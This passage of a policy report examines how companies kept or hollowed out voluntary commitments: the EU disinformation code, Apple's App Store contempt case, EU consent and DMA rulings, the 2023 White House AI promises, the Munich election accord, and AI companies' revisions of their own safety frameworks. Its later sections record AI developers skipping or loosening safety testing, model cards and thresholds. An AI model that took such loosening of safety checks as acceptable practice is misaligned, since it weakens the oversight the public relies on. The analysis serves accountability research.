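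Meta moved away from fact-checking more slowly in Europe than in the United States. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme and replace it with Community Notes, which relies on users to write and rate corrections. Facebook and Instagram kept nine of their 11 European fact-checking measures, but said they would keep the whole chapter "under review" in light of the announcement. TikTok kept some of its own measures on condition that similar services did the same, so if Meta drops its measures, TikTok will have grounds to do so too.

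### What changed in July 2025

The code became a code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025. Since then, the annual independent audit that the Act requires of very large platforms has also covered the commitments they accepted under the code. If the auditors report a failure, the platform has a month to act on their recommendations and report to the Commission.

The audit covers only promises that a platform still makes, so Google no longer has to account under the code for its use of fact-checkers. Each platform also gives the auditors its own benchmarks for measuring compliance, which the code's preamble expects to differ between companies. Rohit Chopra had objected to a similar arrangement for the assessments in Facebook's 2019 order.

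Platforms remained free to join or leave the code and to choose their commitments. Democracy Reporting International calls the converted code "legally binding" but acknowledges that no platform has to sign it. The legal pressure is indirect. Very large platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, and the European Commission accepts that full adherence to the code may count as a suitable way to do so. A platform that leaves can no longer cite its adherence as evidence of compliance and has to defend its own methods.

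A recital in the DSA also lets the Commission count a platform's unexplained refusal to take part in the code against it. Democracy Reporting International reads this to mean that a platform that refuses must show that its alternatives work at least as well. That may overstate the recital's effect, because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty on its own. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, but to fine a company that left the code, the Commission would have to prove that the company's measures against a risk were inadequate.

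It is also unclear what "full adherence" means when each company picks its commitments. The code's preamble asks for all the measures "relevant and pertinent" to a service, but the company is the first to judge which ones qualify. If companies remain free to choose their commitments, enforcement can lead them to promise less. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, terms it considered too vague. The concern is reasonable, since an auditor might interpret those terms more strictly than the company did. Democracy Reporting International responds that the code attaches specific indicators to its commitments, which makes it better suited to audits than the DSA's general wording.

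### The fine against X

X, formerly Twitter, was the first platform the Commission fined under the DSA. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaching three duties. Pingen (2026) sets these out in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

- **Deceptive design.** X sold its blue checkmark, a sign of a verified account, to anyone who paid. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports the Commission's view that X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account.
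- **The advertising repository.** X's public record of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough for outsiders to study.
- **Data for researchers.** X did not give researchers the access to public data that the Act requires.

The decision did not rest on the code. X had left it, and the duties at issue bind every very large platform whether or not it signed. Two of them, on the repository and researchers' access, cover subjects that are also in the code, so X was still legally bound on both after leaving. The decision did not settle whether X does enough against disinformation, the question on which the code would matter as a benchmark.

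Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenue of Musk's other businesses. The inquiry took two years. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X then had 60 working days to explain what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to remedy the other breaches.

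### Delay or groundwork

The remaining signatories have kept reporting, and in 2026 they published their reports for July to December 2025, the first period in which the code had its new status. The European Commission now describes the code as a significant benchmark for the platforms that adhere to it.

Critics can reasonably call the code an exercise in delay. Under the first version, the signatories never arranged the independent review they had promised. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) studied the first reports under the 2022 version, and Democracy Reporting International cites it as evidence of partial compliance and significant gaps in the information. The European Digital Media Observatory, a research and fact-checking network that the EU set up, examined eight commitments for the first half of 2024 and found a "clear gap" in compliance, according to Desmarais (2025)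 in Euronews. The fact-checkers' association EFCSN complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms had ignored commitments for years and were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. When the Commission endorsed the conversion in February 2025, it was still asking platforms for data to fill gaps in their reports and to measure structural indicators, much as it had in 2020.

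On a more favourable reading, the code gave lawmakers something to build on. Platforms had run public advertising libraries for three years before the DSA made them compulsory for the largest services. The Commission's staff wrote the 2020 assessment partly to inform the DSA, and its list of failures helped make the case for independent audits and enforceable access to data. The code's reports also supplied the only figures on how many researchers applied for data under the DSA and how many the platforms turned down. *The EU soft regulation of digital campaigning* (Borz et al., 2024) found that companies did implement commitments on subjects they prioritised, although the study relied on the companies' own reports. Even EFCSN considers the code itself fit for purpose. The EU has since used a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI models, in which a voluntary code helps companies show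 that they comply with a binding law.

The evidence for this reading is stronger on data than on definitions. The 2018 signatories mostly failed to agree on definitions, and binding law had to define political advertising. It is hard to prove that the code delayed legislation in the early years, because nobody can show that the EU would have legislated sooner without it, and the EU had the DSA within about four years. The charge of delay fits the period after 2022 much better. By then the law existed and the platforms had helped to write detailed measures, but they used the months before the first audits to drop almost a third of those measures.

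## Apple's App Store orders and consent banners

The platforms could drop their fact-checking promises because the disinformation code let them leave. A company cannot withdraw from a court order or a statute, but it can comply in form only, as Apple did from January 2024 under a US injunction aimed at a single business practice.

### The 2021 injunction

Apple takes a commission, usually 30 percent, on digital goods that people buy inside iPhone apps. For years it banned developers from using their apps to point customers to cheaper ways of paying, a practice called "steering". Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued in 2020 after Apple removed the game from its App Store for adding another payment system. Apple won nine of the ten claims, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. But in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the steering ban broke California's unfair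 competition law because it kept users from making an informed choice. She ordered Apple to let developers include "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that lead to other ways of paying.

The injunction was 75 words long and did not mention commissions, as the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association, notes in its case summary. Apple had never charged a commission on outside purchases because it had never allowed them. Its appeals ended on 16 January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Apple's new rules took effect the same day.

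### Apple's response

Judge Milan Smith's later opinion for the appeals court, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), describes how Apple designed those rules. In May 2023 the company examined two proposals. One charged nothing on linked purchases but restricted what links could say, how they looked and where they appeared. The other lifted most of those restrictions and charged 27 percent. Apple combined the first proposal's restrictions with the second's commission.

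Apple arrived at the 27 percent commission by taking 3 points off its usual 30 for payment processing, which developers would now have to pay for themselves. Apple believed this discount was too small to persuade many developers to use links, since processing would cost them more than 3 percent. It also studied "breakage", the share of customers who give up on the way to the developer's website.

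A $10 sale shows how the two parts worked together. Inside the app, the developer keeps $7. Through a link, the developer keeps $6.90 if processing the outside payment costs 4 percent, and an average of $5.52 if one customer in five also gives up. Even with free processing, losing just over 4 percent of buyers would cancel the discount. Apple calculated a similar tipping point and then chose restrictions that made links harder to use.

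### Letter and purpose in the contempt ruling

Two months later, Epic asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to enforce the injunction. At a hearing in May 2024, she came to suspect that Apple was withholding the real reasons for its decision, and she ordered it to produce all its documents on the subject. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them but withdrew or lost most of those claims.

The documents damaged Apple's case. Apple had presented a consultants' report dated January 2024 as the basis for its commission, but it appeared to have chosen the rate in July 2023. Staff had picked the phrase "external website" for a warning screen because it "sounds scary". Apple also defended its limits on links as privacy protection, although it allowed the same kind of link for other purposes. Without the documents, an outsider would have had little evidence beyond Apple's notice of compliance.

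On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt, which courts use to make a party obey an order or compensate those harmed by its disobedience. She reasoned that courts look to an injunction's spirit when a party uses a "dubiously literal interpretation" to evade its goals. The appeals court upheld her finding in December 2025 and distinguished the Apple measures that broke the injunction's wording from those that broke only its purpose.

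| Apple's measure | The appeals court's view |
|---|---|
| "Plain buttons" with no visible outline or background | Broke the wording, which requires buttons as well as links |
| Five fixed templates for the text | Broke the wording, which also covers "other calls to action" |
| No links on pages where users buy through Apple | Defeated the purpose |
| A large warning before the user leaves the app | Defeated the purpose |
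| Links that cannot log the user in automatically | Defeated the purpose |
| A 27 percent commission | Amounted to a prohibition, though the text does not mention commissions |
| No links for members of Apple's video and news programmes | Sent back to the lower court |

On the commission, Smith relied partly on the dictionary, where "prohibit" can mean to "severely hinder". He compared Apple with Maryland, which tried to tax a federal bank it had no power to ban. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1819. He also cited a 1949 case in which the Supreme Court warned against letting a company escape contempt whenever an order doesn't name its particular scheme. Courts would have to issue a new order against each scheme, and the company could then invent another.

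A company still has a defence if it reads an order reasonably and in good faith. Apple failed on both counts.

The appeals court also used the injunction's purpose to limit what Gonzalez Rogers could order. She had banned Apple from charging any commission on linked purchases. Smith called this closer to a punishment, because it left Apple no way to clear its contempt by charging a reasonable fee. He suggested a fee based on the costs genuinely necessary for handling links, plus some payment for the intellectual property involved, but nothing for security and privacy features. Apple could charge nothing until the lower court approved a fee. The appeals court also let Apple stop developers from making their own payment links more prominent than Apple's, since users need to see both options to make an informed choice.

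### The Supreme Court case

In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the contempt finding. It will decide whether a court can punish conduct that violates an injunction's "spirit" but isn't mentioned in its text, or only conduct that the order "clearly and unambiguously" forbids (Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). Argument is scheduled for 11 January 2027 (Supreme Court docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026).

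Apple (2026) relies on the appeals court's statement that the injunction "does not address commissions at all". PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt* reports Apple's argument that for more than 140 years courts have held parties in civil contempt only where there was no "fair ground of doubt" that they had broken an order. Apple also says that federal appeals courts disagree, with some looking only within the "four corners" of the order. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order* reports that Epic denies this. According to Atkins (2026) in *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*, Epic replied in November that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole".

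The federal government supports neither side. Its brief rejects the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). But The News International reports that the government still considers contempt justified for some of the link restrictions, including the plain-button requirement.

Apple has a fair point about notice, because a company should be able to know in advance what a court may penalise. The point is weaker because Apple had almost nine months between the appeals ruling and its new rules, studied the effects of its options, and could have asked the judge whether a 27 percent commission complied. Epic Games (2026) notes that Apple called the injunction too broad when it went to the Supreme Court in 2023. If Apple wins, the findings on buttons and templates could still stand because they rest on the injunction's wording,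 but the finding on the commission would be at risk.

Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court* reported that the lower court declined to pause its proceedings during the review. Justice Elena Kagan also refused to pause them in August 2026. Meanwhile, developers in the United States have been able to link to outside payment options without paying Apple a commission.

### Europe's anti-circumvention clause

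The European Union addressed this problem in advance with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Apple has had to comply since March 2024. Article 5(4) requires a gatekeeper to let developers promote outside offers to their customers "free of charge" and make contracts with those customers.

Article 13 of the DMA, an anti-circumvention clause, bars a gatekeeper from undermining effective compliance with an obligation through any behaviour, including technical measures, contract terms and screen design, whatever the obligation's exact wording. A gatekeeper also may not make a right unduly difficult to use or present a choice in a non-neutral way. A frightening warning screen could therefore break the DMA even though the article on steering does not mention warnings.

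Two other provisions strengthen the clause. The gatekeeper must show that its measures achieve the law's aims, so the regulator does not start with the whole burden of proof. The Commission can open a procedure to specify what a particular company must do. But "effective" is still a standard, so a company can dispute what it requires.

Apple and the European Commission have been in dispute over the fees Apple charges developers. In its preliminary findings of June 2024, the Commission accepted that Apple could charge for helping a developer win a new customer, but said Apple's fees went further than this required. Apple changed its terms that August. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaching the steering duty and gave it 60 days to remove the restrictions. In June 2025 Apple announced new charges, which could total up to 20 percent of a linked purchase, and in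 July it appealed to the EU's General Court.

Apple complained that the Commission "continues to move the goal posts" despite many meetings. The complaint is partly fair, because the law requires free promotion but sets no figure for the charges that remain lawful, and the Commission objected to one fee structure after another without publishing an acceptable rate. The American appeals court also left the exact fee to be decided later. But each of Apple's revisions kept a substantial charge on outside sales, and a company that tests how much it can keep charging should expect repeated corrections. Apple complied better with a more concrete duty. On the day of the fine, the Commission closed a separate investigation into how iPhone users choose a browser, because Apple had changed the choice screen and made it easier to remove its own apps.

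### Consent in form

Interface design has caused similar problems in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, informed and unambiguous. Many websites responded by buying ready-made consent pop-ups from specialist suppliers.

Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the pop-ups of the five most popular suppliers on the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. They found 680 sites using them and checked each against three minimal conditions that they drew from European law:

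- The visitor consents by a clear act, such as clicking a button, and not merely by scrolling.
- Rejecting all tracking is as easy as accepting it.
- No optional box is ticked in advance.

Only 11.8 percent of the 680 sites, about 80, met all three. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56 percent had optional boxes ticked in advance. The 11.8 percent applies only to sites that used these suppliers, not to all British websites.

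The researchers then used a browser extension to show different designs to 40 people. Moving the reject button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, so these sizes are rough, but the direction matters because a site could record many more "consents" without changing anyone's opinion of tracking.

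The French data protection authority, the CNIL, made the second condition easy to check. In its 2020 guidance, it said that refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them, and it gave companies until the end of March 2021 to adapt. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their French sites let users accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. It also threatened to fine each company €100,000 for every day it took beyond three months to fix this. Google began adding a "Reject all" button in April 2022.

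This rule is much easier to enforce than the requirement that consent be "freely given", because an inspector can count clicks without knowing what a company intended. But the rule covers only the choice it describes. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google €325 million, partly for steering people towards personalised advertising when they created an account.

### Meta's "pay or consent"

Meta spent years changing its legal reason for using people's data to target ads. When the GDPR took effect, the company said it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. The Irish regulator rejected this in January 2023 and fined Meta €390 million. Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in the data, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in July 2023.

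In November 2023 Meta finally asked for consent, but users could refuse only by paying for a subscription of up to €12.99 a month. Meta had a respectable argument, since the July judgment had said that people who refuse could receive an alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". But the DMA also requires a gatekeeper to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to users who refuse to have their data combined, and the Commission decided that a paid subscription did not qualify. It fined Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025. The fine covered March to November 2024, after which Meta introduced a free version that used less data. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, likened the decision to a tariff. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a new choice between full and reduced data use from January 2026.

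### What the delays were worth

In each of these disputes, an authority outside the company could say what the rule was for, but it took between one and almost eight years to bring about a change.

| Practice | Who interpreted the rule | From duty to change | Money penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's American links | Federal courts | January 2024 to April 2025 | No fine for the commission or link rules |
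| Apple's European links | European Commission | March 2024 to June 2025, with the new terms still in dispute then | €500 million |
| Google's French cookie banner | The CNIL | May 2018 to April 2022 | €150 million |
| Meta's personalised advertising | Irish regulator, Court of Justice, then European Commission | May 2018 to January 2026 | €390 million and €200 million |

Nobody has published what the companies earned from the delays. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that Apple collected more than $10 billion in commissions from its U.S. App Store in 2024. Apple would have kept most of that even with fair links. If fair links would have moved a tenth of it to outside payment, Apple gained about $1.3 billion by blocking them until April 2025. The contempt order did not take away any such gain, and Smith doubted that any sanction could compensate Epic, because nobody could count the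 links that developers would have added.

The European fines were small for companies of this size. Apple's was about 0.15 percent of its yearly revenue, although the DMA allows up to 10 percent. Meta's equalled about half a day of sales. Continuing penalties may give a company a stronger reason to comply. The DMA allows up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, which for Apple would be more than $50 million a day.

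## The 2023 White House commitments and how far they were kept

The White House announced the first large set of promises from AI companies on 21 July 2023. Nobody had the job of saying what those promises were for, as courts and regulators did for Apple's and Meta's obligations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the promises first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, after unveiling its Apple Intelligence features.

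### The eight promises

The July text, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, which means trying to make a model do harm in order to find its weaknesses;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model;
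4. reward outsiders who find and report problems;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are fairly concrete. To protect weights, a company must limit access to people whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect insider threats. Red-teaming must give "significant attention" to five subjects, including weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. But the seventh promise commits companies "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children", and almost any company could claim to be doing both.

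Only the sixth promise requires a company to publish anything, and those reports describe its models, not whether it kept its other promises. The White House appointed nobody to check, set no date for progress reports and attached no penalty. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), then Mozilla's head of public policy, called the commitments "nothing more than a handshake agreement" and objected that academics and civil society groups had little part in drafting them. The White House described the promises as a first step towards binding rules. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but each company can decide when a new law has released it. The White House accord of 2026 at least provides for outside auditors.

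### Which models the promises covered

Five of the eight promises (on red-teaming, weight security, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarks and public reports) apply only to models "in scope". In July 2023 that meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model had to beat. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* calls this explicit focus on frontier models notable. The focus makes sense because the most capable new model is the most likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before.

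The word "current" makes it unclear which models the commitments cover. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, they cover more models every year, and eventually almost every large new model, since almost all of them will be stronger than GPT-4. If the frontier moves, they cover only models stronger than everything on the market when released, and a company that always came second would never have to test its models.

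The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced July's industry frontier with the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This suits companies that joined in September, such as Cohere and Salesforce, which might never have released a model that led the industry but could be expected to improve on their own best. However, the new wording leaves out other models. The table applies both versions to five later models, assuming that the July frontier moves over time.

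| Model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nova (December 2024), stronger than Amazon's Titan but not the strongest on the market | Left out | Covered |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (July 2024), a cheaper and weaker version of GPT-4o | Left out | Left out |
| OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023), an image generator | Probably covered, since it improved on DALL-E 2 | Disputable, since OpenAI's most advanced model was GPT-4 |
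| OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024), released while OpenAI was testing a stronger o1 | Covered | Left out on a literal reading |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024), which OpenAI advertised as faster than its predecessor and equal to it on English text and code | Disputable | Disputable |

The result for o1-preview follows from the word "produced", because a company that keeps its best model in-house can release its second best and truthfully say it has already produced something more powerful. DALL-E 3 is a doubtful case because the September wording dropped the separate comparison for image generators, the products for which the promise about watermarks matters most. Both versions also require a model to be more powerful "overall", so a company could leave out one that was weaker in general but better at, say, virology. Neither document makes clear whether the September wording replaced the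 July wording for the first seven companies.

The September text also softened the duties. Companies now had to consider the five red-teaming subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to red-team and share information in ways consistent with their contracts. These qualifications have innocent explanations, since an image company has little reason to test for self-replication. But they also let a company decide what is relevant and, by signing a confidentiality agreement, limit what it has to share. Harris (2024), who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* that technology lobbyists often arrive at the last minute to change "shalls" to "mays" in legislation. The September changes similarly weakened the companies' duties, though no public evidence shows that companies asked for them.

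### Scoring sixteen companies

Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the most thorough check, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators, on secure storage, insider threats and limits on access. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

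Two of the researchers scored each case separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring at random in the same proportions would agree about half the time, so the agreement was decent but far from complete. The team blamed the vague wording of the promises for much of the disagreement over whether companies had kept them.

The companies scored about 52 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had joined only five months before the cut-off date. Average scores varied widely from promise to promise.

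| Promise | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of origin | 92 percent | 1 |
| Public reports | 64 percent | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55 percent | 0 |
| Sharing information | 53 percent | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35 percent | 6 |
| Help with society's problems | 35 percent | 5 |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34 percent | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17 percent | 11 |

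The high score for watermarks is partly an artefact of the scoring. Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies whose flagship models produce no sound or images, because they had nothing to label. The seven companies whose flagship models do produce sound or images averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any promise. Without the watermark promise, the overall average falls to about 46 percent.

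The same choice affects the lowest score. In their summary, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent for weights, with eleven companies at zero. Their detailed scores give an average of 23 percent, with ten companies at zero, because they gave Palantir full marks as a company that does not develop frontier models. The average is low either way, and even the highest-scoring developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of the three indicators.

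### What a zero or a one means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may have kept its promise without saying so. Companies also have a good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies could probably disclose more without much risk, because each of the three indicators was met by at least one company using public information.

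Some zeros are doubtful for other reasons. Amazon received a zero for outside red-teaming of Nova, but under another indicator the researchers noted that Amazon had reported using outside red-teamers without publishing the results. If the July wording applied to Amazon and the frontier moved, Nova was also out of scope, and the commitment did not require Amazon to test it.

A score of one is just as hard to interpret, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company did. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which any seller wants to advertise. They also all earned the point for taking part in a forum on safety standards, because they had joined a consortium run by a federal agency. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the researchers acknowledge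 that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show that the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 39 percent. Membership itself earned points on two of the 30 indicators, which could account for up to 7 percentage points of that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the early signatories' business better. That seems the most likely explanation for most of the remaining gap, since the leading companies were already red-teaming their models when they promised to do it.

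The scores are also a poor guide to how well companies kept their promises. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first announcement, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, but often weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important problems such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stein-Perlman thought a company could still argue that such a programme kept the fourth promise. He also said OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same promise, citing a 2023 OpenAI document as evidence that the programme did cover them. OpenAI's score on that promise therefore depends on which company statement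 a reader accepts.

Transformer also repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had compressed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The White House text sets no minimum length for red-teaming, so a rushed week of testing still complies with its wording. OpenAI could also have argued, based on its own description of GPT-4o, that the model was not "more powerful" and that the commitment therefore did not require testing it.

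Self-replication was a clearer failure, because the White House had named it. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it in 2024. A Meta spokesperson said the company tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. That is a reasonable technical argument, but Meta decided for itself that the substitute was acceptable. Companies judged their own compliance with other commitments in similar ways. Meta claimed to have shared information with other companies by publishing documents about its models, and Salesforce cited a bounty programme without specifying that it covered Salesforce's own AI. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims, but the companies faced no penalty as a result. The researchers had more praise for Anthropic, which published a page matching each of its promises to what it had done.

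MIT Technology Review got a similar picture when it contacted the original seven companies for the first anniversary. All but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) summarises the result as welcome progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but with big caveats and no clear sign of what the promises themselves had changed. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, which had campaigned against Facebook's privacy practices, told Transformer that companies had built "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. Edelman found something similar in employers' grievance procedures, though in 2024 outsiders could see too little to know how much substance lay behind the AI companies' trappings.

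Wang and colleagues published their study in conference proceedings in October 2025, when its evidence was already more than nine months old. The evidence for later conduct comes only from individual releases, and the early cases depended on how the companies classified their models. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither case proves a breach of the 2023 promises, because the scope clause arguably allowed both.

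### The Munich accord on elections

At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed a separate accord against deceptive AI content in elections. They promised to develop tools to prevent such content, detect it on their platforms, respond to it, and assess their models for election risks. They also promised to work with each other and with civil society, educate the public, and be open about their policies.

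One year later the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the signatories had reported. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, had praised the accord when it was signed. It looked at three occasions on which companies could account for themselves:

- **May 2024.** Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories. About 85 percent answered, and on average they covered three-quarters of their commitments.
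- **September 2024.** The accord's own website invited progress reports. Fewer than half of the signatories sent one.
- **December 2024.** The Brennan Center asked all 27 for more information. Twelve replied.

Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times. Who asks seems to matter, since a committee chairman got nearly twice as many answers as a research institute. Silence is also more telling here than in the White House study, because the Munich signatories that did not reply had promised transparency and then ignored direct requests for it, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for documents that most companies had never promised to publish.

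The Brennan Center used each company's answers to rate its commitments as met, partly met or showing no reported progress, and kept the best rating from the three occasions. It marked commitments that made no sense for a company as not applicable, so lacking a policy on deceptive posts did not affect the chip designer ARM's results. This is fairer than giving full marks by default, as the White House study did for watermarks. Many ratings were partial, usually because the company had given too little detail.

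The Brennan Center accepted the companies' statements as true, so even its best ratings reflect only what the companies said they did. The accord gave outside groups no right to audit the companies and set no common measures, and the companies chose what to report. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but nobody can tell how much of that was due to the accord.

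The answers varied widely in how much an outsider could check. Google told Warner that it had given €25 million to the Global Fact Check Fund, which a journalist could confirm with the fund. X wrote that its "safety teams remain alert" to attempts at manipulation but described no particular step it had taken.

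## How AI companies rewrote their own safety frameworks

The companies that signed at the White House and in Munich accepted a shared list of promises, so researchers could score them against the same text. In Seoul in May 2024, companies each promised instead to write and follow their own safety framework. Companies can rewrite these frameworks, and by July 2026 seven had done so.

### What companies promised in Seoul

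On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

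*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) gave each company until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a framework for severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguard could keep risks below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government rightly highlighted this promise in its press release, because none of the eight White House promises required a company to stop anything.

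But each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. A note to the text states that it "should be possible to assess" a breach, but doesn't name anyone to do so. The companies' approaches to everything in the document also "may evolve", provided they explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. This includes the promise not to develop or deploy, so on the wording alone a signatory could drop that promise and still comply if it publicly explained the change and its reasons, though an unexplained change would be much harder to defend.

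### Late documents and drafts

For *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the companies' frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published theirs before the Seoul summit opened. Seven more companies published between 3 and 17 February 2025, close to the deadline. Twelve developers have now published a framework. Six signatories of the commitments, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu, had not done so by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI.

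xAI met the deadline with a document marked "draft", which it published on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened. It did not publish a final version until 20 August. In July, between the two, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version, a month later, no longer contained them. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the model's results prompted the deletion.

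The final version also loosened other commitments. In the draft, xAI had committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may also provide" certain outsiders with unredacted versions of its publications. It had promised to tell law enforcement of certain threats "immediately" and now wrote "we may notify". Zhu found that xAI weakened or removed 17 commitments in this revision and strengthened ten. xAI revised its framework again in December 2025 and June 2026. In the June revision, it replaced its only numerical limit on dishonesty, a promise that its models would lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, with wording that gave no number. The old limit was very lax, but an outsider could check it. xAI has published no changelog or statement about any of these revisions.

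Google had its framework ready early, but it published the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro only weeks after opening the model to the public. In the Seoul commitments, Google had promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on its models, but the text sets no date for the report. Stelling and colleagues found that Google's own framework listed the dangerous abilities it tracked but did not commit the company to publishing its test results. Google could therefore argue that it had broken neither document. For several weeks, however, people were using the model while only Google and anyone it had told could know how close the model came to any threshold.

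### Anthropic's early revisions

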